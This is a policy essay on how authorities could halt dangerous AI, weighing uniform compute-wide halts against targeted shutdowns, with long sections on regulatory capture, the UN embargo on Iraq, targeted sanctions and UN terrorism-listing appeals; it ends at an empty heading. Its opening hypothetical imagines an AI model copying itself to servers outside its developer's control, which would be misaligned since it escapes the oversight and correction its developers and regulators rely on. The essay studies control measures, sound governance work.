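# Uniform and targeted enforcement in AI control, and the risk of capture

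## The choice between stopping everyone and stopping one

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to halt an AI system that turns out to be dangerous, and governments have begun to use a few of them. Some methods stop every system of a given kind at once, while others let an official stop a single chip, model, company or country and leave the rest running. A selective power disrupts fewer people, but its holder can turn it against a rival or a critic. A power that can only stop everyone is harder to misuse in that way, but it also stops a great deal of harmless work, and its holder may hesitate to use it even when the danger is real.

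Suppose testers catch a widely used AI model copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. The authority in charge could take that one model out of service. It could stop everything the developer does, because the developer's other models came out of similar training and may share the fault. Or it could stop all large-scale AI computing, at every company, until someone works out what went wrong. Withdrawing the one model disrupts little but may miss the problem, while a general halt is much more likely to contain it but would also stop an enormous amount of unrelated computing.

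The general halt is uniform enforcement. Once triggered, a uniform measure applies to every actor in a stated class, and nobody can switch it on or off for one of them. Withdrawing the model and closing the developer are targeted enforcement, in which the authority applies the measure to an individually identified chip, model, company, person or country.

### What a halt can single out

The target of enforcement can be as small as one request or as large as a country. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) or a whole company account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a chip that runs only with valid authorisation, so the target would be the chip and whatever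 was running on it. Export controls often target whole countries. No single off switch covers every case, because powerful AI systems run across many machines at once.

Whether a power to stop AI can be used against a single target depends on both engineering and law, and people often conflate the two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the name "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that the world would need to halt AI development on demand. Legal permission and technical means don't always go together. A statute might let an official ban one model but leave the official no way to stop it, because its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are already on thousands of private computers. A cloud company can usually cut off any one customer, whether or not the law lets a government demand it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder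 of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a scheme in which chips either all keep running or all stop, which would remove the technical means of stopping only some of them. The difference between a technical limit and a legal one matters most when the people in charge change, because a new government can repeal a law much faster than it can replace the world's chips.

The wording of an order is also a poor guide to how much it stops. The June 2026 US order was directed at only two models from the developer Anthropic but had wide effects. This can happen when companies share hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. An order to close that data centre would therefore stop Anthropic's work there. Loss of service to people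 or systems that were not the reason for a measure is called collateral shutdown.

Epoch AI's figures also indicate how much other computing a general halt would stop. It estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Smaller language-model companies and systems for biology, image generation and the ranking of social media feeds used some of the rest. If the faulty model in the example came from a developer of OpenAI's size, a halt on all AI compute would stop about six to nine times as much computing by others as by that developer. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share over the next few years, which would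 lower that ratio.

### Capture and abuse

The opposite danger is that the power to halt is captured or abused. An enforcement power is captured when it comes to serve a private or factional interest, often that of a party it exists to restrain. It is abused when someone uses it for an end other than its stated purpose, such as punishing a critic. Either can happen without the other. An official can abuse the power without being lobbied, for example by shutting down a company for criticising the government. If one company's engineers sincerely persuade a regulator that only companies like theirs are safe, the regulator may be captured while still believing that it is protecting the public.

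The classic account of capture is Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler reasoned that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, so an established industry will often prefer that the state keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Stigler also allowed for the reverse case, close to what abuse means here, in which an industry is "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes".

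One of Stigler's examples suggests that making rules uniform doesn't guarantee they are safe from capture. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Each limit applied equally to every truck in its class, but the states had drawn the classes in a way that favoured the railways. Stigler then compared weight limits across the states and found them looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (and trucks less of a threat) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.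 This pattern is only a correlation, and the road-quality result could simply reflect the damage heavy trucks do to bad roads, so the two-station rule is stronger evidence of favouritism towards the railways.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though the idea is now associated with Stigler. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Later writers have also widened the idea. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts as capture any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, including rules that are too weak.

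AI regulation seems vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology law, points to fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies they regulate, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise seek advice from people who have it, and those people work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists other groups that might sway a central regulator to slow AI down because it threatens their livelihoods, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies.

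Evidence that capture has already happened is more mixed. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and one former congressional staffer mentioned exemptions for particular companies. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, which is Stigler's central case. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 instances of 27 capture patterns in 100 news articles from around four policy events, most often the claim that regulation stifles innovation. These are reported attempts and practices, and the count cannot show how many official decisions changed as a result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations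 and finds little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after controlling for comment length. But public comments are only the visible part of industry's efforts to influence policy. Thirteen of the 17 experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues identified advocacy as important, and much of that takes place at private meetings and dinners.

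Almost none of this research is about stopping anyone. When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. Still, the two kinds of influence apply easily to enforcement. A company can try to have a rival stopped, or it can seek an exemption to continue while others under the same measure must stop.

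### The case for general rules

The best-known argument for making officials burden everyone comes from a dispute over advertising on trucks. *Railway Express Agency v. People of State of New York*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington's teaching edition of the 1949 decision, describes a New York City ordinance that let businesses advertise themselves on their own delivery trucks but forbade them to carry anyone else's advertisements. Railway Express sold space on its trucks to a cigarette brand and a circus, and a magistrate fined it. The company objected that a cigarette advertisement distracts drivers equally whoever owns the truck.

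The US Supreme Court upheld the ordinance unanimously. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. A ruling that government may not regulate some conduct at all leaves the conduct unregulated, while a ruling that a rule is unequal still lets the government act if it does so more broadly. Jackson preferred the second kind of ruling because of its effect on officials. He wrote that arbitrary government becomes easy when officials may "pick and choose only a few to whom they will apply legislation", since a few people cannot punish them at the polls. An official who has to impose the same burden on everyone will face everyone's anger, and so will want a good reason first.

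Applied to AI, this argument favors uniform enforcement, because a government that must stop all large developers in order to stop one will not do it out of spite. The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the people who bear the burden can retaliate, but a halt on AI computing would fall heavily on foreigners who have no vote in the country that orders it. The second is that somebody watches how the authority defines the class of developers it stops. Gillman and colleagues ask their students whether New York could have banned advertising on vehicles whose owners' surnames begin with M to Z. Such a rule is general in form but still arbitrary. A halt on "all developers with more than a certain number of chips" could be just as arbitrary if only one developer had that many.

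Jackson accepted that a rule could cover some people and not others if the distinction bore on the rule's purpose. He voted to uphold the ordinance because advertising for hire seemed to differ in a real way from advertising one's own goods. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, trusted the city more. He reasoned that local officials might know that owners' own advertisements caused less trouble, and that equal protection does not require that "all evils of the same genus be eradicated or none at all". On that view, an authority may deal with the danger it has found and leave similar ones for later.

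### Proportionality

Those who favour targeted measures usually appeal to proportionality, the principle that a measure should reach no further than the danger that justifies it. If one model copies itself without permission, it is hard to justify switching off a laboratory's protein research. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call compute controls "often a blunt tool". They propose that governments exempt small-scale computing and non-AI chips, use the controls only against harms too large to put right afterwards, review the thresholds at least once a year, and provide safeguards such as judicial review. They estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so the exemptions would cover nearly all chips.

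Proportionality can sometimes favour a broader order. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that a technique for breaking one laboratory's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any single laboratory can respond. If the self-copying in the example came from a training method used across the industry, an order against one model would leave the danger in other models unaddressed.

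There is a deeper difficulty. Someone has to judge who is dangerous, and that judgement is the discretion that Jackson distrusted. One way to limit it is to fix the criteria in advance. Mehta borrows from bank regulation, which demands larger reserves from banks with riskier assets, and scores each model *m* by a formula:

ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) is the product of *C*, the effective compute used to train the model, *A*, its autonomy, and *R*, its reach, or the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. If two models have equal training compute, but one has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 and the other 0.2 and 0.1, their scores are 0.4*C* and 0.02*C*, a twentyfold difference. A higher score brings stricter controls,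 such as isolation from networks or slower deployment. Applying the same formula to everyone while varying the burden seems to satisfy both Jackson and proportionality. But an official still has to estimate autonomy and reach, and Mehta leaves the coordinating agency final discretion over how strict the sector-wide requirements become.

### Why compute is a point of control

All of this assumes that the authority can stop someone, and for AI the most practical way to do that is to control the hardware. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data, algorithms and trained models. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control them: large installations are easy to detect, a supplier can deny chips to a particular user, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and very few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese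 company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

Ownership is nearly as concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The hardware is also hard to hide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts its total power demand at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption.

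Controlling hardware gives governments more control over how AI models are trained than over how they are used. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in one or more large data centres, but a single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer, and copies can end up almost anywhere if the model is stolen or publicly released. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, so hardware controls become less effective over time.

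A government that wants to halt most of the world's AI computing needs the cooperation of only a few firms. This also makes the power easier to capture, because anyone who wants to use it for their own ends has to win over only a few firms and officials. Some of those firms also compete with customers whose computing they would have to shut off. Google and Amazon, for example, rent chips to Anthropic, and Google develops its own models.

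Five questions make it possible to compare powers as different as a trade embargo and a licence inside a chip:

1. Whom can the power single out: a chip, a model, a company, a country, or nobody?
2. Who holds it, and whose consent does the holder need before using it?
3. Who bears the cost, including people who had no part in the danger?
4. Who can appeal, to whom, and does the halt continue in the meantime?
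5. Who is exempt, and who decides that?

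## The UN embargo on Iraq and the move to targeted sanctions

No government has ordered a general halt to AI computing, so evidence about how a broad measure affects the people under it has to come from other fields. One well-documented case is the trade embargo the United Nations placed on Iraq in August 1990 and kept until after the US-led invasion of 2003. The suffering that people blamed on it turned governments against such embargoes, and they have mostly used narrower sanctions since.

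Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661 (1990)* required every state to stop importing goods from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, to stop supplying goods to "any person or body" in either, and to withhold money from the Iraqi government and from businesses there. These rules applied regardless of existing contracts, but strictly medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food were exempt. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, while Cuba and Yemen abstained. A committee of all fifteen monitored the embargo. Later that year, *Resolution 665* called on navies in the area to stop and inspect ships, and *Resolution 670* confirmed that the embargo covered aircraft.

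The embargo is only a limited parallel to a general halt on AI. It was uniform inside Iraq, where it applied to ordinary people as much as to the ruling party, but it was targeted among countries, because the Council had singled out Iraq (Kuwait came under the ban only because Iraq was occupying it). Justice Jackson argued that general rules protect people because officials who burden everyone will have to face everyone's anger. Iraqis had little of that protection, since they could not vote out the governments that sat on the Council. The embargo is therefore good evidence about collateral harm and about how a target responds, but not about whether a truly uniform power would restrain the people who hold it.

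### The embargo and oil-for-food

A US-led alliance drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991, but the Council kept the embargo and would lift it only if Iraq destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000) lists the conditions under which an embargo does most harm to health: many countries take part, it covers everything, it starts quickly, the target relies on imports, and other economic and social shocks occur at the same time. Iraq met all of them. It had imported about 70 per cent of its food, and allied bombing had wrecked much of its water, power and sewage systems. According to MERIP, national product per head fell from about $3,500 to under $700. Drezner's review of sanctions research, *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011), gives a smaller fall in national output, of roughly half.

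In April 1995 the Council passed the first of several resolutions that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Negotiations with Baghdad over this oil-for-food programme were slow, and exports resumed only in December 1996. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of an investigation led by the former US central banker Paul Volcker, explains how the programme worked. Iraq chose its own buyers but had to charge what the UN considered a fair market price. The buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the money could be spent only on humanitarian and other purposes the Council allowed. In all, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. The inquiry concluded that the programme helped feed Iraqis from 1997 to 2003, according to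 PBS's *Oil for Food Report Released*.

### The dispute over child deaths

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, argue that the claim that the embargo killed half a million children is false, and they trace where that number came from. The claim was for years the main charge against the embargo.

A small 1995 survey in Baghdad for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, using field staff supplied by the Iraqi government, led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When interviewers returned in 1996 and 1997, this time with international supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. The correction attracted little notice. In May 1996 Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, said on television that even if the sanctions had killed half a million children,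 "the price is worth it".

Unicef's 1999 survey was much larger and seemed to settle the matter. Its interviewers visited about 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq, which the government controlled, and 14,000 in the autonomous Kurdish north. They took full birth histories from women aged 15 to 49 who had ever married. In the centre and south, deaths of children under five rose from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–1989 to 131 in 1994–1999. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. A panel of experts checked the procedures and found no problems, but the government had again provided the interviewers in the centre and south.

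After the regime fell, researchers surveyed the whole country three more times, covering 21,000 households in 2004, 18,000 in 2006 and about 36,000 in 2011. None of these surveys shows the huge jump. All three put the death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. The early figures in the 2004 survey were so low that its organisers sent interviewers back to every household, but the figures were still low. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted.

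GICJ, a campaign group, rejects that conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, but the case for it is strong. Unicef itself helped to run two of the later surveys. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that older women tend to leave out some of the children they lost, but mothers would have had to leave out about two in every three deaths to reconcile the figures. The UN has since raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70. It is less clear how the data were falsified. Dyson and Cetorelli suggest either pressure on the interviewers or tampering during data entry.

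Even so, Dyson and Cetorelli say that the embargo greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. Child mortality kept falling in neighbouring countries while Iraq made little progress, and by 2010–2015 Iraq's rate was about twice theirs. Some of that gap may be due to the embargo, but Iraq's progress began to slow in the early 1980s, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of sanctions from those of two wars, the bombing and the government's conduct.

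### How the Iraqi government gained

The Iraqi government began rationing food almost as soon as the embargo started. Dyson and Cetorelli think the rations probably kept some children alive. According to a study that Drezner cites, the market price of a month's food for a family rose 250-fold in five years. The rations must therefore also have made families more dependent on the state.

Drezner reviews theories of why an embargo can strengthen a dictator. An authoritarian leader stays in power mainly by rewarding a small group of supporters, and does not need to provide much for everyone else. An embargo makes ordinary goods scarce, so permission to import or sell them becomes very valuable, and the leader decides who gets it. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?*, cite Iraq in the 1990s as a case where the regime shifted the losses onto its opponents and strengthened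 its rule in the process.

The oil-for-food programme also let the Iraqi government choose who bought its oil. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that it chose buyers in order to influence foreign policy and public opinion in its favour, as part of a campaign to end the sanctions. The Committee's report discusses at length the political and preferential allocations in Russia and France, both of which had vetoes on the Security Council. This comes close to capture, because a party under restraint was using an exemption to win over the people restraining it. It's hard to know how much the oil affected either country's position, because both also had ordinary commercial reasons to want the embargo relaxed.

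Iraq also collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments through the programme, made up of $229 million in surcharges on oil, $1.02 billion in fees for after-sales service and $530 million in fees for inland transport. The committee traced kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold humanitarian goods, though it stressed that an agent might have paid without the company's knowledge. The inquiry estimated that Iraq made about six times as much, $10.99 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme, according to a statement on ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service. Thousands of trucks crossed the border with little or no inspection.

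So the embargo weakened the country but strengthened the government against its own people. Policymakers had expected a quick coup, and none came. But Drezner also judges that the sanctions were quite effective in keeping Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction, the stated reason for keeping them after 1991.

### The turn to targeted sanctions

Antiwar activists at first welcomed the embargo as a peaceful alternative to military action, Joy Gordon writes in *Smart Sanctions Revisited* (2011). By the late 1990s, two UN secretaries-general had called sanctions a "blunt instrument", and several governments began designing more targeted ones. In 1998 Switzerland started the Interlaken Process, a series of meetings on financial sanctions such as freezing the assets of named people. This led the Swiss to commission a manual from Brown University in 2001, which included a model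 Security Council resolution. Germany followed with the Bonn-Berlin Process, on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden with the Stockholm Process, on how the UN administers sanctions. The UN last imposed a new comprehensive embargo in 1994, on Haiti.

Drezner thinks the idea spread partly because it suited everyone involved. The United States and Britain wanted to keep sanctions available. Russia, China and France wanted to protect their trade with countries under sanctions, and humanitarian groups wanted to spare civilians. The new measures also burdened the governments imposing them so little that those governments could leave them in place indefinitely. This removed one of the pressures to reconsider them, and it raised the question of how a person on a sanctions list could appeal.

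The most systematic evidence on how well targeted sanctions work comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) describes its method. The consortium took all 23 sets of targeted sanctions that the UN had imposed on countries or groups since 1991 and divided them into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures, purpose or target changed substantially. It recorded 290 variables for each episode and scored success separately for three purposes: to coerce the target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by raising its costs or cutting off resources, and to signal that it had broken an international norm.

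| Result | Coercing | Constraining | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Failure | 80% | 56% | 43% |

Biersteker says that studies of sanctions of every kind usually report success about a third of the time. The studies define success differently, so this doesn't show that broad sanctions work three times as well as targeted ones. One well-known dataset gave a success rate of 34 per cent, but a critic who re-examined the same cases got about 5 per cent. The consortium's scores also can't be used to isolate the effect of sanctions, because the UN combined them with diplomacy in 97 per cent of episodes and military force was in use in 55 per cent. In Sierra Leone, for example, a ban on diamond exports probably helped to bring rebels to a ceasefire in 2000, but British troops were there too.

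Targeted sanctions had many of the same side effects as the embargo. The consortium found unintended consequences in 91 per cent of episodes. Corruption and crime increased in 69 per cent, authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54 per cent, and there was humanitarian harm in 39 per cent. This is partly because the consortium counts a wide range of measures as targeted, from a travel ban that affects one person to an oil embargo that affects most of a population.

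Drezner concludes that targeted sanctions are generally more humane than broad ones but no better at winning concessions, and in many ways worse. Arms embargoes, for instance, favour whichever side already has the most weapons. Comprehensive embargoes also seem to end civil wars sooner, so they could sometimes be more humane. Drezner suggests that broad sanctions might work better because they could act through mass unrest or the fall of the government, as well as through unhappy elites putting pressure on their leader. A targeted sanction depends on those elites, so it fails if the leader can keep them content. Drezner also warns that Iraq was an extreme case and a risky basis for general policy.

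### Overcompliance

A narrow sanction can also affect people and businesses well beyond its target, because private companies have to carry it out. Banks often refuse business that the sanctions allow, a practice known as overcompliance.

A bank has much more to lose from one forbidden payment than it can earn from many lawful ones. International banks need access to the American financial system, and Drezner reports that a warning from the US Treasury was enough to make foreign bankers drop terrorist entities, for fear of losing that access. Banks have the same fear about innocent customers. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from a charity that works in a country under sanctions, and puts the chance that some of the money will reach a listed person at one in 10,000 each year. If that mistake would cost the bank $1 billion in fines and lost business, the expected loss is $100,000 a year,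 twenty times what the bank earns from the charity. The bank will close the account even though the charity has done nothing wrong.

This problem is hard to fix without weakening the sanctions, because the banks' caution also makes the sanctions effective. According to Biersteker, Al-Qaida almost entirely lost the ability to move money across borders through ordinary banks after 2001.

### Sanctions and mortality since Iraq

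If narrower sanctions had solved the humanitarian problem, death rates in countries under sanctions should be similar to those elsewhere. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) tested this in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They compared death rates in years with and without sanctions, allowing for income, war, schooling and other factors, and gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled those under sanctions. Sanctions were associated with higher mortality in every age group. They estimate that unilateral sanctions, meaning those the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN, caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 368,000 to 761,000. Children under five made up about half of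 the deaths they attribute to sanctions since 1970.

Rodríguez and colleagues give two answers to the objection that countries come under sanctions when things are already going badly. First, mortality did not rise before sanctions began, and it kept rising the longer they lasted. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 per cent in the first three years and by more than 10 per cent after the sixth. Second, they used UN voting records as a natural experiment. A government that votes very differently from Washington is more likely to face American sanctions, but its votes should have no direct effect on its people's health. This second test is weaker support for the headline figure, because for unilateral sanctions it gave clear results only for newborns and infants, and because governments that vote against Washington may also run their health services badly. Most of the estimates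 did hold up when the researchers allowed for differences in economic policy.

The study found no detectable effect for UN sanctions, but Rodríguez and colleagues caution that their data could not rule out a substantial one. The result may reflect the reforms of the 1990s, since the UN has avoided comprehensive embargoes and the United States often hasn't. However, an earlier study linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. A separate analysis of 88 cuts in foreign aid, a fairly narrow kind of sanction, found that mortality among children under five rose by 3.6 per cent and maternal mortality by 6.4 per cent, according to Think Global Health.

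Critics have pointed to Iran, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) notes that Iranian life expectancy shows no clear break when sanctions changed, but does not take this as proof that they did no harm. Overcompliance, shortages of medicine and higher treatment costs may hurt patients for years before national death rates change, and families and health services can absorb some of the damage. Majdzadeh had also co-written a 2025 letter with Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, *Beyond national resilience*, that called the mortality study's evidence compelling. An independent replication would be valuable because Rodríguez is an expert witness in litigation over Venezuela, which is under US sanctions, and the think tank that funded the research employs critics of those sanctions.

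### Sanctions and AI shutdowns

The success rates for sanctions are weak evidence about whether an AI shutdown would work, because a sanction works by pressuring someone to change a decision, while a chip without power stops running regardless of what its owner decides. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that threats of sanctions tend to work better than the sanctions themselves, and that leaders who fear for their lives if they give in often hold out. The closest thing to a shutdown in the consortium's data is a sanction meant to constrain, and even then the target could often find another supplier. A shutdown could fail in the same way if enough hardware stayed out of the authority's reach.

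The same technology can disable a model or sanction its developer, depending on how an authority uses it. If a government switches off a developer's chips because the model running on them is dangerous, it is disabling the model. If it threatens to keep them off until the developer changes its safety practices, it is applying a sanction, and it should expect the developer to bargain, look for allies and perhaps wait for a new government.

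The problems with exemptions carry over more directly. During a general halt on AI computing, hospitals and power grids might still need some of it, and somebody would have to decide who got how much. Whoever decided would have the kind of power that the Iraqi government had over food and oil contracts. Letting the large AI developers choose which customers could use the exempt computing would be especially unwise, since they would be among the main targets of the halt. Cloud companies might, like banks, turn away lawful customers who looked too much like forbidden ones.

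The companies under a halt and the authority imposing it would probably also dispute how much damage it had done. The companies would hold most of the records and have strong reason to exaggerate, while the authority would have reason to play the damage down. In Iraq, better surveys replaced the government's numbers only after the invasion, so an authority planning a halt would do well to arrange independent measurement beforehand.

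It should also decide in advance what would end the halt. Biersteker argues that comprehensive sanctions are hard to relax step by step, because any easing looks like weakness and may encourage the target to hold out. A halt that was to last until "someone works out what went wrong" could run into the same difficulty, particularly if the people in charge disagreed about whether anyone had worked it out.

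## Sanctions lists: mistakes, political listings and appeals

Targeted sanctions replace one decision about a whole country with many decisions about individual names. The people who keep the list can add a name by mistake or for political reasons. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on a UN terrorism list before the UN removed him. The United States has put half the judges of the International Criminal Court on its own sanctions list because of how they ruled. It removed a Russian aluminium company from that list in under ten months, after the listing had disrupted the world market for the metal.

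### How the UN lists terrorism suspects

In October 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1267, which froze the Taliban's funds because the Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. A resolution in December 2000 extended the freeze to bin Laden, Al-Qaida and anyone associated with them. A committee of all fifteen Council members kept the list, and in the autumn of 2001 it added names like this:

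1. A UN member state proposed a name, usually on the strength of its own intelligence.
2. It gave the committee as much supporting information as it chose to. This was often very little, and the other members rarely saw the underlying evidence.
3. The other members had 48 hours to object. Any one of them could block the listing, but silence counted as consent.
4. If nobody objected, the committee published the name and every UN member had to freeze the person's assets. From January 2002 states also had to impose a travel ban and an arms embargo.

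The committee did not warn people before listing them, because a warning would have given them time to move their money, and it did not hear them afterwards either. A person who wanted to come off the list had to persuade a government to raise the matter, and any single committee member could then block the removal. The state that had proposed a name could therefore keep it on the list indefinitely, even if the other fourteen members wanted it removed.

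The Council has since tightened the procedure. A state must now submit a statement of its case, the committee publishes a summary of its reasons, and members have ten working days to object. The list is still in use. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced a new name in March 2026, with the same three consequences.

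### Yassin Kadi's case

The US Treasury froze Kadi's American assets on 12 October 2001, alleging that Muwafaq, a charity he had founded, passed money to Al-Qaida. The UN committee listed him on 17 October, and the European Union, which carries out UN sanctions through its own regulations, froze his assets there on 19 October. Kadi denied supporting terrorism, and no court ever convicted him of it.

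Kadi sued in the EU's courts that December. In 2005 the lower court ruled against him. It held that it could not review a Security Council decision, even indirectly, unless the decision broke one of the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture.

The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It reasoned that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the UN resolution behind it, and that no treaty obligation could override the fundamental rights on which EU law rests. The court accepted that the EU could freeze someone's money without warning, but held that the EU then had to tell the person why, at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer the allegations and a judge could check them. The EU had told Kadi nothing, so the court annulled the freeze as far as it concerned him, but left it in force for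 up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure.

The EU took less time than that. The European Commission obtained the UN committee's summary of its reasons for listing Kadi, sent it to him, received his comments and listed him again in November. Kadi sued again and won in 2010, and the EU institutions and Britain appealed.

The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in July 2013 and ruled that giving reasons was no longer enough. If the listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must produce information or evidence to support them, and the court must find that at least one is well founded and sufficient to justify the listing. The authority can show secret material to the judges alone, but the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified and how far they can rely on material the person has not seen. In Kadi's case, the judges found one allegation too vague to answer and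 the others unsupported.

The EU had lost partly because it didn't have the evidence. It was enforcing a decision that other governments had based on their own intelligence, and it had only the UN committee's summary. Defenders of the old system had reason to worry that a state might refuse to share a source with 27 other governments and their courts. If regional courts each struck names off, suspects could also move their money to wherever the freeze had lapsed. But under the old system, nobody outside the listing state would check the facts.

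The dispute was nearly over by the time of the 2013 judgment. The UN had removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, and the United States removed him from its own in November 2014. After his first victory in the Court of Justice, he had received an explanation for his listing, but his assets had stayed frozen.

### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, which later reviewed Kadi's listing. It did so largely in response to the first Court of Justice judgment fifteen months earlier. The Ombudsperson is an independent reviewer whom a listed person can approach without a government's help. The office spends about four months collecting information from states, then two months questioning the petitioner and discussing the answers. Either stage can be extended by two months. The Ombudsperson then assesses whether there is now enough information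 to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

At first the committee could disregard the report, and one member's objection was enough to keep someone listed. Since 2011 a recommendation to keep a name on the list is final, and a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name listed. A member that opposes removal can still refer the case to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. A request takes roughly ten months to a little over a year, including time for the committee to read the report.

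The office had accepted 111 requests by late September 2024, according to the United Nations (2024), though none had arrived in the previous six months. Earlier that year, the United Nations (2024) reported that 100 cases had gone through the whole process. The committee had granted 70 requests and denied 30, removing 65 people and 28 organisations. The share granted doesn't measure how many listings were mistakes, because people with good cases are more likely to apply, and someone whom the committee listed correctly in 2001 may have cut all ties with Al-Qaida since. Before the office existed, most of those removed would have had little chance of getting off the list.

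The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on other UN lists, including the separate Taliban list, have no equivalent, and neither do people whom a single government puts on its own list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian lawyer, was the first Ombudsperson, from 2010 to 2015, and handled Kadi's request. She later became a judge at the International Criminal Court, and in August 2025 the United States put her on its own sanctions list.

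### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

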